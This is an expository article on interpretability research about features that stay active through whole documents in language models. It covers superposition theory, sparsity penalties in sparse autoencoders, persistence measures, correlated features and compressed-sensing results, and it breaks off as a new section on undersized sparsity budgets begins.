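# Features in Language Models That Stay Active Through Whole Documents

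## What document-level features are and how their sparsity is counted

A document-level feature is a property of a text, such as being in French, being Python code or dealing with medicine, that a language model represents on most of the words in the documents it applies to and hardly anywhere else. Most documents lack the feature altogether. The usual theory of how language models store features and the usual tool for finding them both count how rare a feature is word by word. The result can be the same for a feature that is active throughout one document in a hundred and for one that is active a few times in every document.

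### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model holds a vector at each token position, and each layer updates it. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state. A hidden state has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, two small open models common in this research. Each position receives information from the positions before it, so its hidden state can represent the topic or language of the passage as well as the current token.

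A feature is a property of the text that the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail the working hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states. If "French" is active with strength 2 and "about medicine" with strength 1, the hidden state is twice the French direction plus the medicine direction, plus the contributions of any other active features. Measuring how far the hidden state points along the French direction (a dot product) then recovers the 2.

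Features can be read without error only if their directions are at right angles. A space of 768 dimensions has room for just 768 such directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. It causes interference. When the French feature is active, it slightly shifts the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues argued that this interference is worth accepting when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because an inactive feature doesn't disturb the others.

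An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) divides the harm from interference into two parts, using the probability p that a feature is active. Two overlapping features can interfere when only one is active, which happens at a rate proportional to p, or when both are active, which happens at a rate of p² if they are independent. The benefit of storing a feature also grows with p, so as features get rarer, the harm from joint activity shrinks faster than the benefit. This argument depends on features being independent as well as rare. At p = 0.8%, two independent features are both active on about one token in 15,600.

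### The sparse autoencoder and its budget

Superposition hides features from anyone who inspects a vector one entry at a time, so researchers train a second, much wider network to take the vectors apart. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a vector x from inside the model (in most later work, the hidden state) and computes

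$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The first equation, the encoder, compares x with one learned pattern per latent, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The result is the code f, a long list of activations, most of them zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up one learned direction per latent, each weighted by its activation. These directions form the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

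Training adjusts the weights to minimise, over T tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_t\rVert_1\Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The goal is a low L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so training uses L1 as a proxy. L1 pulls every activation towards zero, including those of latents that should be active. The penalty can also fall without the code becoming sparser, if the activations shrink and the decoder's directions grow longer to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the directions at length one.

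Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is always k. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this per-token limit in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across the whole batch, so k is the average L0 per token. Some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. Outside training, a fixed threshold estimated from many batches replaces the ranking.

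All three rules count an active latent once for every token where it is active. If a "French" latent stays active for 800 tokens, it incurs the L1 penalty 800 times, or takes up a place in the budget 800 times, even though stating once that the text is French would be enough.

### Three densities

Bricken and colleagues define the density of a feature as the fraction of tokens on which it has a nonzero value. Text in Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of their training tokens. The same figure could result from a few documents written entirely in Arabic or from isolated Arabic words scattered across the corpus. Describing a document-level feature therefore requires three numbers: the share of documents in which it occurs, its density within those documents, and its density over the whole corpus. If documents are equally long, the density over the whole corpus is the product of the other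 two numbers.

Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of documents and is active on 80% of their tokens. Its corpus density is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. Now suppose someone knows only the 0.8% and treats every token as a separate draw. A document of 1,000 tokens would then escape the feature with probability 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.0003, so 99.97% of documents would contain it, typically on about eight tokens each. In fact 1% of documents contain it, on about 800 tokens each. The forecast for the next token goes just as wrong. Given that the feature is active now, its chance of being active at the next token is 80%, where independence would give 0.8%. (The 80% assumes that the gaps fall at random within the document. If they come in clumps, as with long English quotations in a French article, the chance is higher still.)

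A high chance of staying on is not enough to identify a document-level feature, because some latents are on most of the time in every kind of text. A latent that was active on 80% of all tokens would also have an 80% chance of being active at the next token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts these dense latents into classes, including ones that track position in the text and ones for parts of speech.

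The remedy is to compare with the feature's usual level. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, define persistence at a lag of τ tokens as

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{average level } \tau \text{ tokens after activation} - \text{overall average}}{\text{average level at activation} - \text{overall average}} .$$

A value of 1 means that the whole rise remains after τ tokens, and 0 means that the level is back to normal. Luo and colleagues apply the formula to the strength of the hidden state along a latent's direction. If it is applied to on/off activity instead, the feature in the example scores (0.8 − 0.008)/(1 − 0.008), about 0.80, at every lag until the document ends, and the dense latent scores 0.

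| Feature, in documents of 1,000 tokens | Share of documents | Density within them | Corpus density | Chance of being on at the next token, if on now | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Scattered at random | 99.97% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Dense everywhere | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a similar correction by subtraction, using chunks of text instead of single tokens. Its "persistence lift" is the chance that a feature fires in both of two neighbouring chunks in a document, minus the same chance after chunks are shuffled across documents. For the example feature and chunks of a few dozen tokens, the lift is roughly 1% minus 0.01%.

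A feature can stay active over a few tokens because of the sentence rather than the document. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues use a shuffled control, which splices together sentences from different documents and so keeps the continuity within each sentence but not between sentences. A document-level feature should therefore stay active longer in natural text than in the shuffled text.

Of the three densities, the share of documents is the easiest to get wrong when measured from a latent alone, because one stray activation is enough to count a document. A latent that misfired on one token in 10,000 would be active in nearly 10% of 1,000-token documents. Many weak activations are misfires. When Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when it was strongly active. Any count of documents therefore depends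 on the activation threshold.

### Two kinds of independence

In this literature, "independent" can mean two different assumptions. The first is that different features are independent at the same token, so knowing that "French" is on doesn't change the odds that "about medicine" is on. The second is that the same feature is independent at successive tokens, so knowing that "French" is on at one token doesn't change the odds that it is on at the next.

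How strongly features are correlated is separate from how long they stay active. Language and topic may be nearly unrelated across a corpus, yet both last for whole documents. "Noun" and "plural noun" are closely linked at any one token, but neither stays active for long. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in duration with a sentence about photosynthesis. They expect a feature such as "discussion of plant biology" to be active over the whole sentence, while "plural noun" is active on particular words, such as "plants".

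Persistence also doesn't change the average overlap between independent features. If two features have the figures from the example and each occurs in its own random 1% of documents, they are both active on 0.0064% of tokens, the same p² as for two scattered features. But all of that overlap is in one document in 10,000, where they are both active on 64% of tokens.

The standard toy model of superposition makes both assumptions. In the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a single vector drawn independently of the others. Every feature is zero with a fixed probability, and in the basic case the features are independent of each other. Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated features, which relaxes the assumption about different features, but the inputs still have no order, so a feature can't persist from one input to the next.

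For sparse autoencoders, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive both assumptions from the loss. Minimising squared error plus a penalty amounts to looking for the most probable code, given a prior belief under which a code's probability falls exponentially with its penalty. The penalty is a sum over tokens. The exponential of a sum is a product, here with one factor per token:

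$$P(f_1,\ldots,f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}(f_t)},$$

where R is the penalty at one token. A probability that splits into such factors describes independent tokens. Since every factor has the same form, the prior also expects as many active latents at token 5 as at token 500. Lubana and colleagues extend the result to TopK and BatchTopK by writing their limits on the number of active latents as sums over tokens too.

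L1 and TopK differ in how they treat latents at the same token. L1 also sums over latents, so it treats them as independent. TopK makes them slightly dependent, because exactly k must be on, but it treats every set of k latents as equally likely.

The practical effect of this assumption is less obvious than the algebra, because data can override a prior. The encoder computes its code from the hidden state, so if the French direction is present at every token of a document, a French latent can fire at every token. Luo and colleagues found that hidden states do stay aligned with a latent's direction for a while after it fires, even in dictionaries trained without information about token order. But the loss doesn't reward continuity, because reordering the tokens leaves it unchanged. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them for training. The assumption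 matters when several codes reconstruct the text about equally well. One latent that stays on then scores about the same as several latents that fire in turn, but only the single latent looks like a document-level feature to someone reading the code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical results show how persistence would affect interference if features had certain statistics, but not whether a trained model's features have them. In experiments on artificial data, researchers choose the true features, so they can compare a dictionary's latents with them directly. The results apply to language only to the extent that the chosen features are realistic.

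Observations of single neurons or latents in trained models can prove that persistent units exist. They are weaker evidence of how common such units are, since people tend to report the clearest cases. They also don't separate properties of the model from properties of the text. A latent may stay active through an Arabic passage merely because Arabic tokens come in runs, a problem that Bricken and colleagues discuss at length. To test whether the model used their Arabic latent, they removed its contribution, and the predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. Without such a test, a unit that stays active shows only that the information is present.

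Correlations between hidden states at different positions measure how much carries over through a document for all features combined. They do not show which features are responsible. Luo and colleagues point out that different features can produce the same correlation in two sequences.

Results from standard dictionaries depend on the dictionary as well as the model. If no single latent stays active through a French text, the model may still hold one steady French direction that the dictionary has split among many latents. Dictionaries with a built-in link between tokens can instead overstate persistence. If their training rewards codes that change little from token to token, finding such codes is not evidence that the model's own features persist. Stronger evidence would be that reconstruction is as good as it was without the reward, and that the persistent latents predict something the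 training did not reward, such as the subject of the text or the model's later behaviour.

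## What persistence changes in the theory of superposition

Persistence alone changes nothing in the standard toy model of superposition. The model has no time axis, so a feature that stays on for a whole document has the same effect as one that turns on at random, provided the two are equally common overall. The theory changes because document-level features occur together. A medical article activates many medical features at once. As a result, features are correlated at single tokens, some documents have more active features than others, and the same interference recurs from token to token.

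### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built the model to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they made up their own. Each input is a list x of n feature values. (Here x stands for the features themselves, not for the hidden state.) A feature is on with probability p, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. A matrix W squeezes the list into a hidden vector h = Wx with only m entries, fewer than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

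$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction of feature i, and the bias b adds one adjustable number to each reading. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance I_i sets how much an error in feature i costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on p. When every feature is always on (p = 100%), the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and doesn't store the other three. At p = 20%, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 10%, it stores all five in the shape of a pentagon.

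The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, every overlapping pair adds a penalty proportional to (W_i·W_j)², and the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With it, Elhage and colleagues group the loss by the number k of features that are on:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} p^k(1-p)^{n-k}L_k .$$

L_k adds up the errors over all combinations of k active features. As p shrinks, inputs with one active feature or none dominate. If all features are equally important and the active one has value 1, then

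$$L_1 = \sum_i \big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is the error in reading the active feature. The second is interference, the false readings that feature i causes in features that are off. If W_i and W_j point away from each other, the false reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias can also remove small positive false readings, but it lowers the true readings as well.

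In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension. One points up and the other down, so the hidden state is f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads both correctly unless both are on, in which case they cancel and the decoder reads both as off. If each feature is independently on with probability p, this happens with probability p², and because both readings are then wrong, the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.8%, the expected error is 0.013% when the features share the dimension and 0.8% when only one is stored.

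The p² in this result comes from assuming that the two features are independent. If both are on for a share q of tokens, the same arithmetic gives a loss of 2q from sharing, so sharing helps only if 2q is less than p. This means each feature must be on for less than half of the tokens where the other is on.

Elhage and colleagues list three main assumptions behind their data: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and they differ in importance. They also sample features independently, but don't list this as a main assumption. By sparse they mean that features "only rarely occur", and in their language examples this means on few tokens. Most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music, though the music feature would already stay active for several tokens in a row. They knew that features in real text aren't independent. They wrote that studying correlated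 features "seems essential for understanding superposition in the real world", and their open questions include what happens when features aren't independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have nevertheless used sparse and uncorrelated features.

### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues created correlated features by grouping them into sets. One random draw switches a whole set on or off, while the strengths of its features remain independent. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature can be on at a time.

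With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. Anticorrelated pairs ended up in opposite directions, which is ideal for them because this arrangement fails only when both members are on, which never happens.

Three correlated pairs don't fit into two dimensions at right angles, so the network put the members of each pair side by side, where each strengthens the reading of the other. When it had too little capacity for this, it merged them, storing one direction for (a + b)/√2 and losing the difference between a and b. Merging depended on how common the features were. None of the three pairs merged while p was below about 5%, and all three had merged by about 25%.

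A larger run had two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Features within each set were nearly perpendicular, but they overlapped with features in the other set. If language models did the same, the features of a medical article would barely interfere with each other, and would overlap instead with features that rarely appear beside them, such as those of Python code. Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could then ignore superposition within a narrow slice of the data. They were much less confident that their geometric results would carry over to real networks than that superposition itself would.

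These sets are also an extreme case, because if one member is active, all of them are. Features that merely tend to occur in the same documents are less strongly correlated.

### The order of the tokens

Take a corpus of toy inputs in which every feature stays on for long stretches, and shuffle it. Each input keeps its features, so each term of the loss keeps its value, and so does the total. The W and b that were best before the shuffle are still the best. The expected loss makes the reason explicit:

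$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_A P(A)\,\ell(A).$$

Here A is a set of features that are on at the same token, P(A) is the share of tokens with exactly that set, and ℓ(A) is the average error on those tokens. Persistence concerns how the sets at successive tokens are related, and the formula does not depend on that. The same argument holds for any loss computed separately for each token.

The toy model does respond to how common a feature is overall. In the pentagon, with p = 5%, Elhage and colleagues made one feature more common, and the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

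The same goes for a second toy model that Shi and colleagues describe, from Scherlis and colleagues (2022). In it, features can share dimensions if their kurtosis exceeds 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it is high for features that are rarely on. An on/off feature with a density of 0.8% has a kurtosis of about 123, whether its activity is concentrated in 1% of the documents or spread across all of them.

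The order of the inputs can still affect which solution training reaches, even though it doesn't change which solution is best. In two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues often saw gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the weights) get stuck in a worse arrangement, and long runs of similar inputs might influence which one. The argument also doesn't apply to a language model as a whole, because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so shuffling a text changes the task.

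Document-level features can satisfy the toy model's assumptions exactly if they occur in documents independently of each other, but real document-level features do not occur independently.

### Features that share documents

Suppose the document-level feature from the earlier example, active on 80% of the tokens in 1% of documents, represents a topic. A second feature represents one of the topic's technical words and is active on 5% of the tokens in those documents and 0.05% of the tokens in all others. Assume also that the two features activate independently within a document. The topic feature then has a corpus density of 0.8%, and the word feature has a corpus density of about 0.1%.

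| Per million tokens | Features share documents | Features independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 400 | 8 |
| Only the topic feature on | 7,600 | 7,992 |
| Only the word feature on | 595 | 987 |
| Neither on | 991,405 | 991,013 |

The two features are active together about 50 times as often as they would be if they were independent, but their correlation coefficient is only 0.14. A small correlation between rare features can therefore mean that they are active together far more often than they would be by chance.

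Overlap between the two features' directions would also affect the word feature more than the topic feature. The topic feature is on for 40% of the tokens where the word feature is on, so it would disturb a large share of the word feature's readings. The word feature is on for only 5% of the tokens where the topic feature is on. If the two features have strengths of 1 and share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, the arithmetic above gives 800 errors per million tokens. Dropping the word feature gives 995, so sharing reduces errors by about 20%. If the features were independent, sharing would give 16 errors per million tokens, a reduction of 98%.

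When two document-level features always occur in the same documents, having them share a dimension is worse than dropping one of them. If those documents contain 1% of all tokens, and each feature is independently active on 80% of the tokens there, both are active on 0.64% of all tokens. Representing them as opposite directions then gives a loss of 1.28%, while dropping one gives a loss of 0.8%.

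Persistence isn't the cause of this correlation, but it sets a ceiling on it. Let R₁ and R₂ be the persistence of two features, measured on their on/off activity as before, and let ρ be the correlation between their densities across documents. If, within each document, the features are independent of each other and from token to token, the law of total covariance gives

$$\text{correlation at the same token} = \rho\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

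In the example, the topic feature has a persistence of 0.80 and the word feature has a persistence of 0.024. Their densities rise in exactly the same documents, so ρ = 1, and the formula reproduces the correlation of 0.14. Two document-level features with persistence 0.80 could reach a correlation of 0.80. Features whose densities don't vary between documents have no persistence, so they can't become correlated in this way.

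Correlation between features isn't always harmful, as the side-by-side pairs showed. In experiments on lists of the words in real texts, Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when the overlap between features reflects how they occur together.

### Crowded documents

If thousands of features switch on independently, the number that are on at once hardly varies. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they compare their toy model with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Theorems in compressed sensing assume a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Because the toy model's features are independent, its inputs stay under such a limit with high probability.

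If 10,000 features are each active on 0.5% of tokens, independently of one another, the average token has 50 active features, with a standard deviation of 7, and fewer than one token in 10,000 has 80 or more. If instead half of the documents average 20 active features per token and the other half average 80, the overall average is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to 31 and tokens with 80 or more become common. An average correlation of about 0.002 between pairs of features is enough to produce this change, because there are 50 million pairs.

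How much crowding matters depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) on decoding with a single linear map. To recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, the map needs a width that grows roughly as k², where k is the largest number of features that can be active together. Raising k from 50 to 80 therefore multiplies the required width by about 2.6. Sparse optimisation, which looks for the smallest set of features that accounts for each hidden state, needs a width of the order of k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features, and the same increase in k multiplies it by about 1.5. Both results guarantee accuracy on every allowed input, and the lower bound for linear maps applies only when k is small. A trained network can manage with less width if it recovers features less accurately in documents where many are active.

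The toy decoder would make such errors because it has one bias per feature for the whole corpus. Take 768 dimensions and random directions, whose typical overlap is 1/√768, or about 0.036. If k features are on with strength 1, the interference on the reading of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/768). A bias of −0.5 blocks everything below 0.5. With 20 active features, about 0.1% of false readings get through, and with 80 about 6%. A stricter bias would protect the crowded documents but weaken the true readings everywhere else. (This is a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed interference.)

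There is indirect evidence that the number of active features varies in real models too. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of two language models' hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways the states vary. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't change along the sequence. Intrinsic dimension isn't a count of active features, but the rise would be surprising if that count were fixed.

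### Interference that comes back

When errors at different tokens are independent, averaging removes most of them. A persistent feature causes much the same error at every token. Suppose that the interference on a reading has variance s² at each of n tokens, and that any two of these errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

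$$s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n}+r\right].$$

For n = 100 and r = 0.5, this variance is 0.505s², against 0.01s² for independent errors. Averaging over a hundred tokens therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two tokens with independent errors. More tokens barely help, because the variance never falls below rs². This is a textbook result in statistics, but the value of r is uncertain. If all the interference came from features like the topic feature, r would equal their persistence, 0.80. A value of 0.5 would mean that such features supply about five-eighths of the variance and momentary features supply the rest.

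Correlation between errors at different tokens matters when a model combines information from many tokens. It doesn't affect a prediction that depends on a single hidden state, because the error at that token is equally large either way. Attention, which collects information from earlier positions in the text, takes a weighted average over them. Averaging 100 tokens evenly would cut independent errors to a tenth of their typical size, but would cut errors with r = 0.5 only to 71%. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, averaging barely reduces the error in either case. The same limit applies to a researcher who averages a latent's activation over a document to classify it.

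Averaging also helps in reading document-level features. The French direction is present at token after token, so averaging preserves its reading while shrinking interference from passing words, though not from other persistent features. A constant error is also easier to correct than a fluctuating one. If "French" keeps raising the reading of some other feature, a later layer could in principle read "French" from the same hidden states and subtract its contribution. The calculation doesn't show that trained models do this.

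### Fewer examples than tokens

Tokens from the same document carry overlapping information about a document-level feature, so a corpus contains less information about the feature than its length suggests. In 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, about ten documents, give or take three, contain the topic feature. The feature's density is 0.8%, and an estimate of it from these million tokens has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.009 points if the tokens were independent. The formula for averaged errors also implies that the million tokens estimate this density about as precisely as 1,250 independent tokens would.

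Joint activity is even harder to learn about. Two such features that occur independently across documents appear together in only one document in 10,000, so there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 documents contains both. In that case, a network that stored the two in opposite directions would incur no extra loss for it in training, but would misread both on most tokens of the first document that contained them.

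Language models train on far more than 1,000 documents, but they also have far rarer features. If two independent features each occur in one document in 100,000, both occur in only one document in ten billion. Shuffling the tokens, as researchers do when they train sparse autoencoders, makes each batch more varied but doesn't add any documents to the corpus. The toy model doesn't have this problem because researchers can generate as many artificial inputs as they need.

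### Where shared activity helps

So far persistence has mostly made things harder. In compressed sensing, signals that share their active entries can instead be easier to recover. In terms of features, put the feature values at several tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix X, so that the hidden states are the columns of H = WX. Given H and the directions W, the task is to work out which features are active. Let k be the number of features that are active at one or more of these tokens. Chen and Huo (2006), in *Theoretical Results on Sparse Representations of Multiple-Measurement Vectors*, showed that only one X with k or fewer active features fits the hidden states if

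$$k < \frac{\mathrm{spark}(W)-1+\mathrm{rank}(H)}{2}.$$

The spark is the smallest number of feature directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. It is at most m + 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent hidden states. Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, proved that the rank of X can replace the rank of H in the condition, and that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the condition fails, some X of the same rank has a rival that produces the same hidden states.

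For a single token the rank is 1, and guaranteeing recovery of k active features takes 2k dimensions, even with the best possible directions. If the features' strengths form k linearly independent patterns across tokens, k + 1 dimensions are enough. For 50 active features, that means 51 dimensions instead of 100.

When features stay active across several tokens, those tokens together can be enough to identify them even if one token is not. Suppose the hidden state has three dimensions and two features are active. Their directions span a plane. Two other features span another plane, and the two planes meet in a line. A hidden state on that line could have come from either pair, so one token may not be enough to tell which pair is active. If the same two features stay active and their strengths vary, the hidden states at several tokens spread out over one plane, and only the directions of the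 active features lie in it.

If the strengths don't vary, every token repeats the same hidden state, so the rank stays at 1 and a thousand tokens are no better than one. Davies and Eldar give this as the reason earlier worst-case guarantees showed no advantage from extra signals. A document-level feature that holds a constant strength throughout a text therefore offers no such gain. Fluctuations in strength help, and so do gaps where a feature drops out for a few tokens, because they also change the pattern.

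If the strengths are random, the signals are unlikely to repeat each other in a way that adds no information. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) shows that, under suitable conditions on the directions, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of signals. Most cases also need fewer dimensions than the worst case. Davies and Eldar note that, for almost every choice of directions, k + 1 dimensions are enough to determine almost every set of k strengths from a single signal. Extra signals let us check from the data whether the solution is unique. When the rank equals k, they also let a fast algorithm replace the search through all possible combinations. The algorithm checks whether each direction lies in the space that the signals span.

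The theorem applies only partly to language. It assumes that the directions are known and the hidden states have no noise, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions. The larger obstacle is that k counts every feature active anywhere in the passage. If 30 features persist through 100 tokens and each token adds 20 others of its own, k can reach 2,030. With 100 tokens in 768 dimensions, the theorem's guarantee holds only for k up to 433. To benefit from the 30 shared features, a method would first have to separate them from the others. It would also have to process several tokens together, which the toy model's decoder and the standard sparse autoencoder don't do.

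## Experiments on data whose features are known

Experiments with known features can also use real data. Prieto and colleagues took their features from real text, so the correlations between them come from actual topics instead of being randomly generated.

### Passages as bags of words

The data describe passages rather than individual tokens. They come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, divided into records that are each a line or a paragraph. Each sample covers a block of 20 consecutive records and marks which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, occur anywhere in it. "Hospital" is marked the same way whether it occurs once or 30 times. Every possible block is a sample, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records. The 1.8 million samples therefore contain only about as much text as 90,000 non-overlapping blocks.

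Prieto and colleagues call this setup Bag-of-Words Superposition. The network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with the feature list x, the m dimensions and the matrix W as before.

### How interference becomes constructive

The network's reading of feature i has a part from the feature itself and a part from all the others:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

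The sum is the interference. To see when it helps, leave out the ReLU and measure each feature as a deviation from its average, which makes the bias unnecessary. The best such network keeps the m directions in which the data vary most, known as the principal components, and WᵀW is the projection onto them. Now suppose that the covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every pair of features, has rank m or less. All the variation then lies within m dimensions, the projection loses nothing, and x'_i equals x_i. Rearranging gives

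$$\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j = \big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,x_i .$$

The interference supplies exactly the part of the reading that the feature's own direction does not. For example, if ten words always occur together and the network has one dimension, each word's direction has a squared length of 1/10. When the words are on, each supplies a tenth of its own reading and the other nine supply the rest. A word that occurred alone would get a reading of only 0.1, but that never happens in these data.

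The ten squared lengths add up to 1, the number of dimensions. For any projection onto m dimensions, the squared entries of W add up to m, because m of the projection's eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. A network that reads each feature from its own direction needs a squared length of about 1 per feature, or about d for d features. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 with the projection and about 10,000 with separate directions. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, therefore favours the projection. The smaller weights are useful only if the projection is accurate, which requires the covariance to be close to low rank, because the error is the variance outside the m leading components.

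Real text meets this condition only roughly, so some false readings remain, but a ReLU with a negative bias can remove them. Prieto and colleagues use the term linear superposition for features that a linear decoder can read accurately even though their directions overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' correlated data, by contrast, every principal component carried substantial variance, and dropping any of them merged the features in a pair.

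### Bottlenecks and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues first tried twelve artificial features with correlations arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. When the bottleneck had fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, just as a linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and relied on the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

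The networks trained on text gave similar results. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports, and the science cluster contained separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them. Prieto and colleagues judged the clusters by eye on two-dimensional maps, though the clusters appeared with all three mapping methods they used.

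In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often the months occur together. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. "December" raised the reading of "Christmas", but all twelve months together barely affected it, as expected, because directions spread around a circle nearly cancel when added. As the number of dimensions grew, the months moved towards right angles before the rarer Roman numerals did.

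The network's reading of a word can depend heavily on context, as it did for "Beatles". The network barely responded to the word when it was the only one in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reading. In similar passages without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the reading low.

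Only the most frequent words were in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, using 50% of variance explained as the threshold, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 of these words and another 4,073 that needed a nonlinear decoder. About 5,400 words were in neither group. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained formed sensible clusters, so a network can place a word in the right topic without storing much about the word itself.

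### What this means for features that share a topic

As calculated earlier, a network gains little from pointing a topic feature and the feature for one of its technical words in opposite directions. The bag-of-words networks suggest that related features can instead point in similar directions and support each other's readings. But this makes the word falsely appear present whenever the topic comes up without it. If a language model did this, its hidden state would point partly along the "Beatles" direction throughout an article about the band, even at tokens far from the name. A raw projection that stays high through a document could then belong to a word feature instead of a document-level one.

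Longer passages made this sharing more effective. When Prieto and colleagues put more records into each sample, more words were active at once, but it took fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. Having many features active in a document may therefore do less harm than a calculation with random directions suggests, provided that those features are correlated.

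The experiment shows the effect of correlations within passages, whatever their source, but it does not test persistence. A sample has no token order, so a word that occurs once at the end of a passage looks the same as one that occurs in every sentence.

Prieto and colleagues came closer to testing persistence when they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict which words had appeared so far at each position in a 512-word window. The target for a word switches on at its first occurrence and stays on until the window ends. The clusters and the circle of months appeared again. But they didn't compare these targets with ones that switch off, so the result doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of correlation.

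### A budget that is too small

Sparse autoencoders are used to recover features from a model's hidden states. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested what a sparse autoencoder learns when its sparsity budget is smaller than the number of active features.

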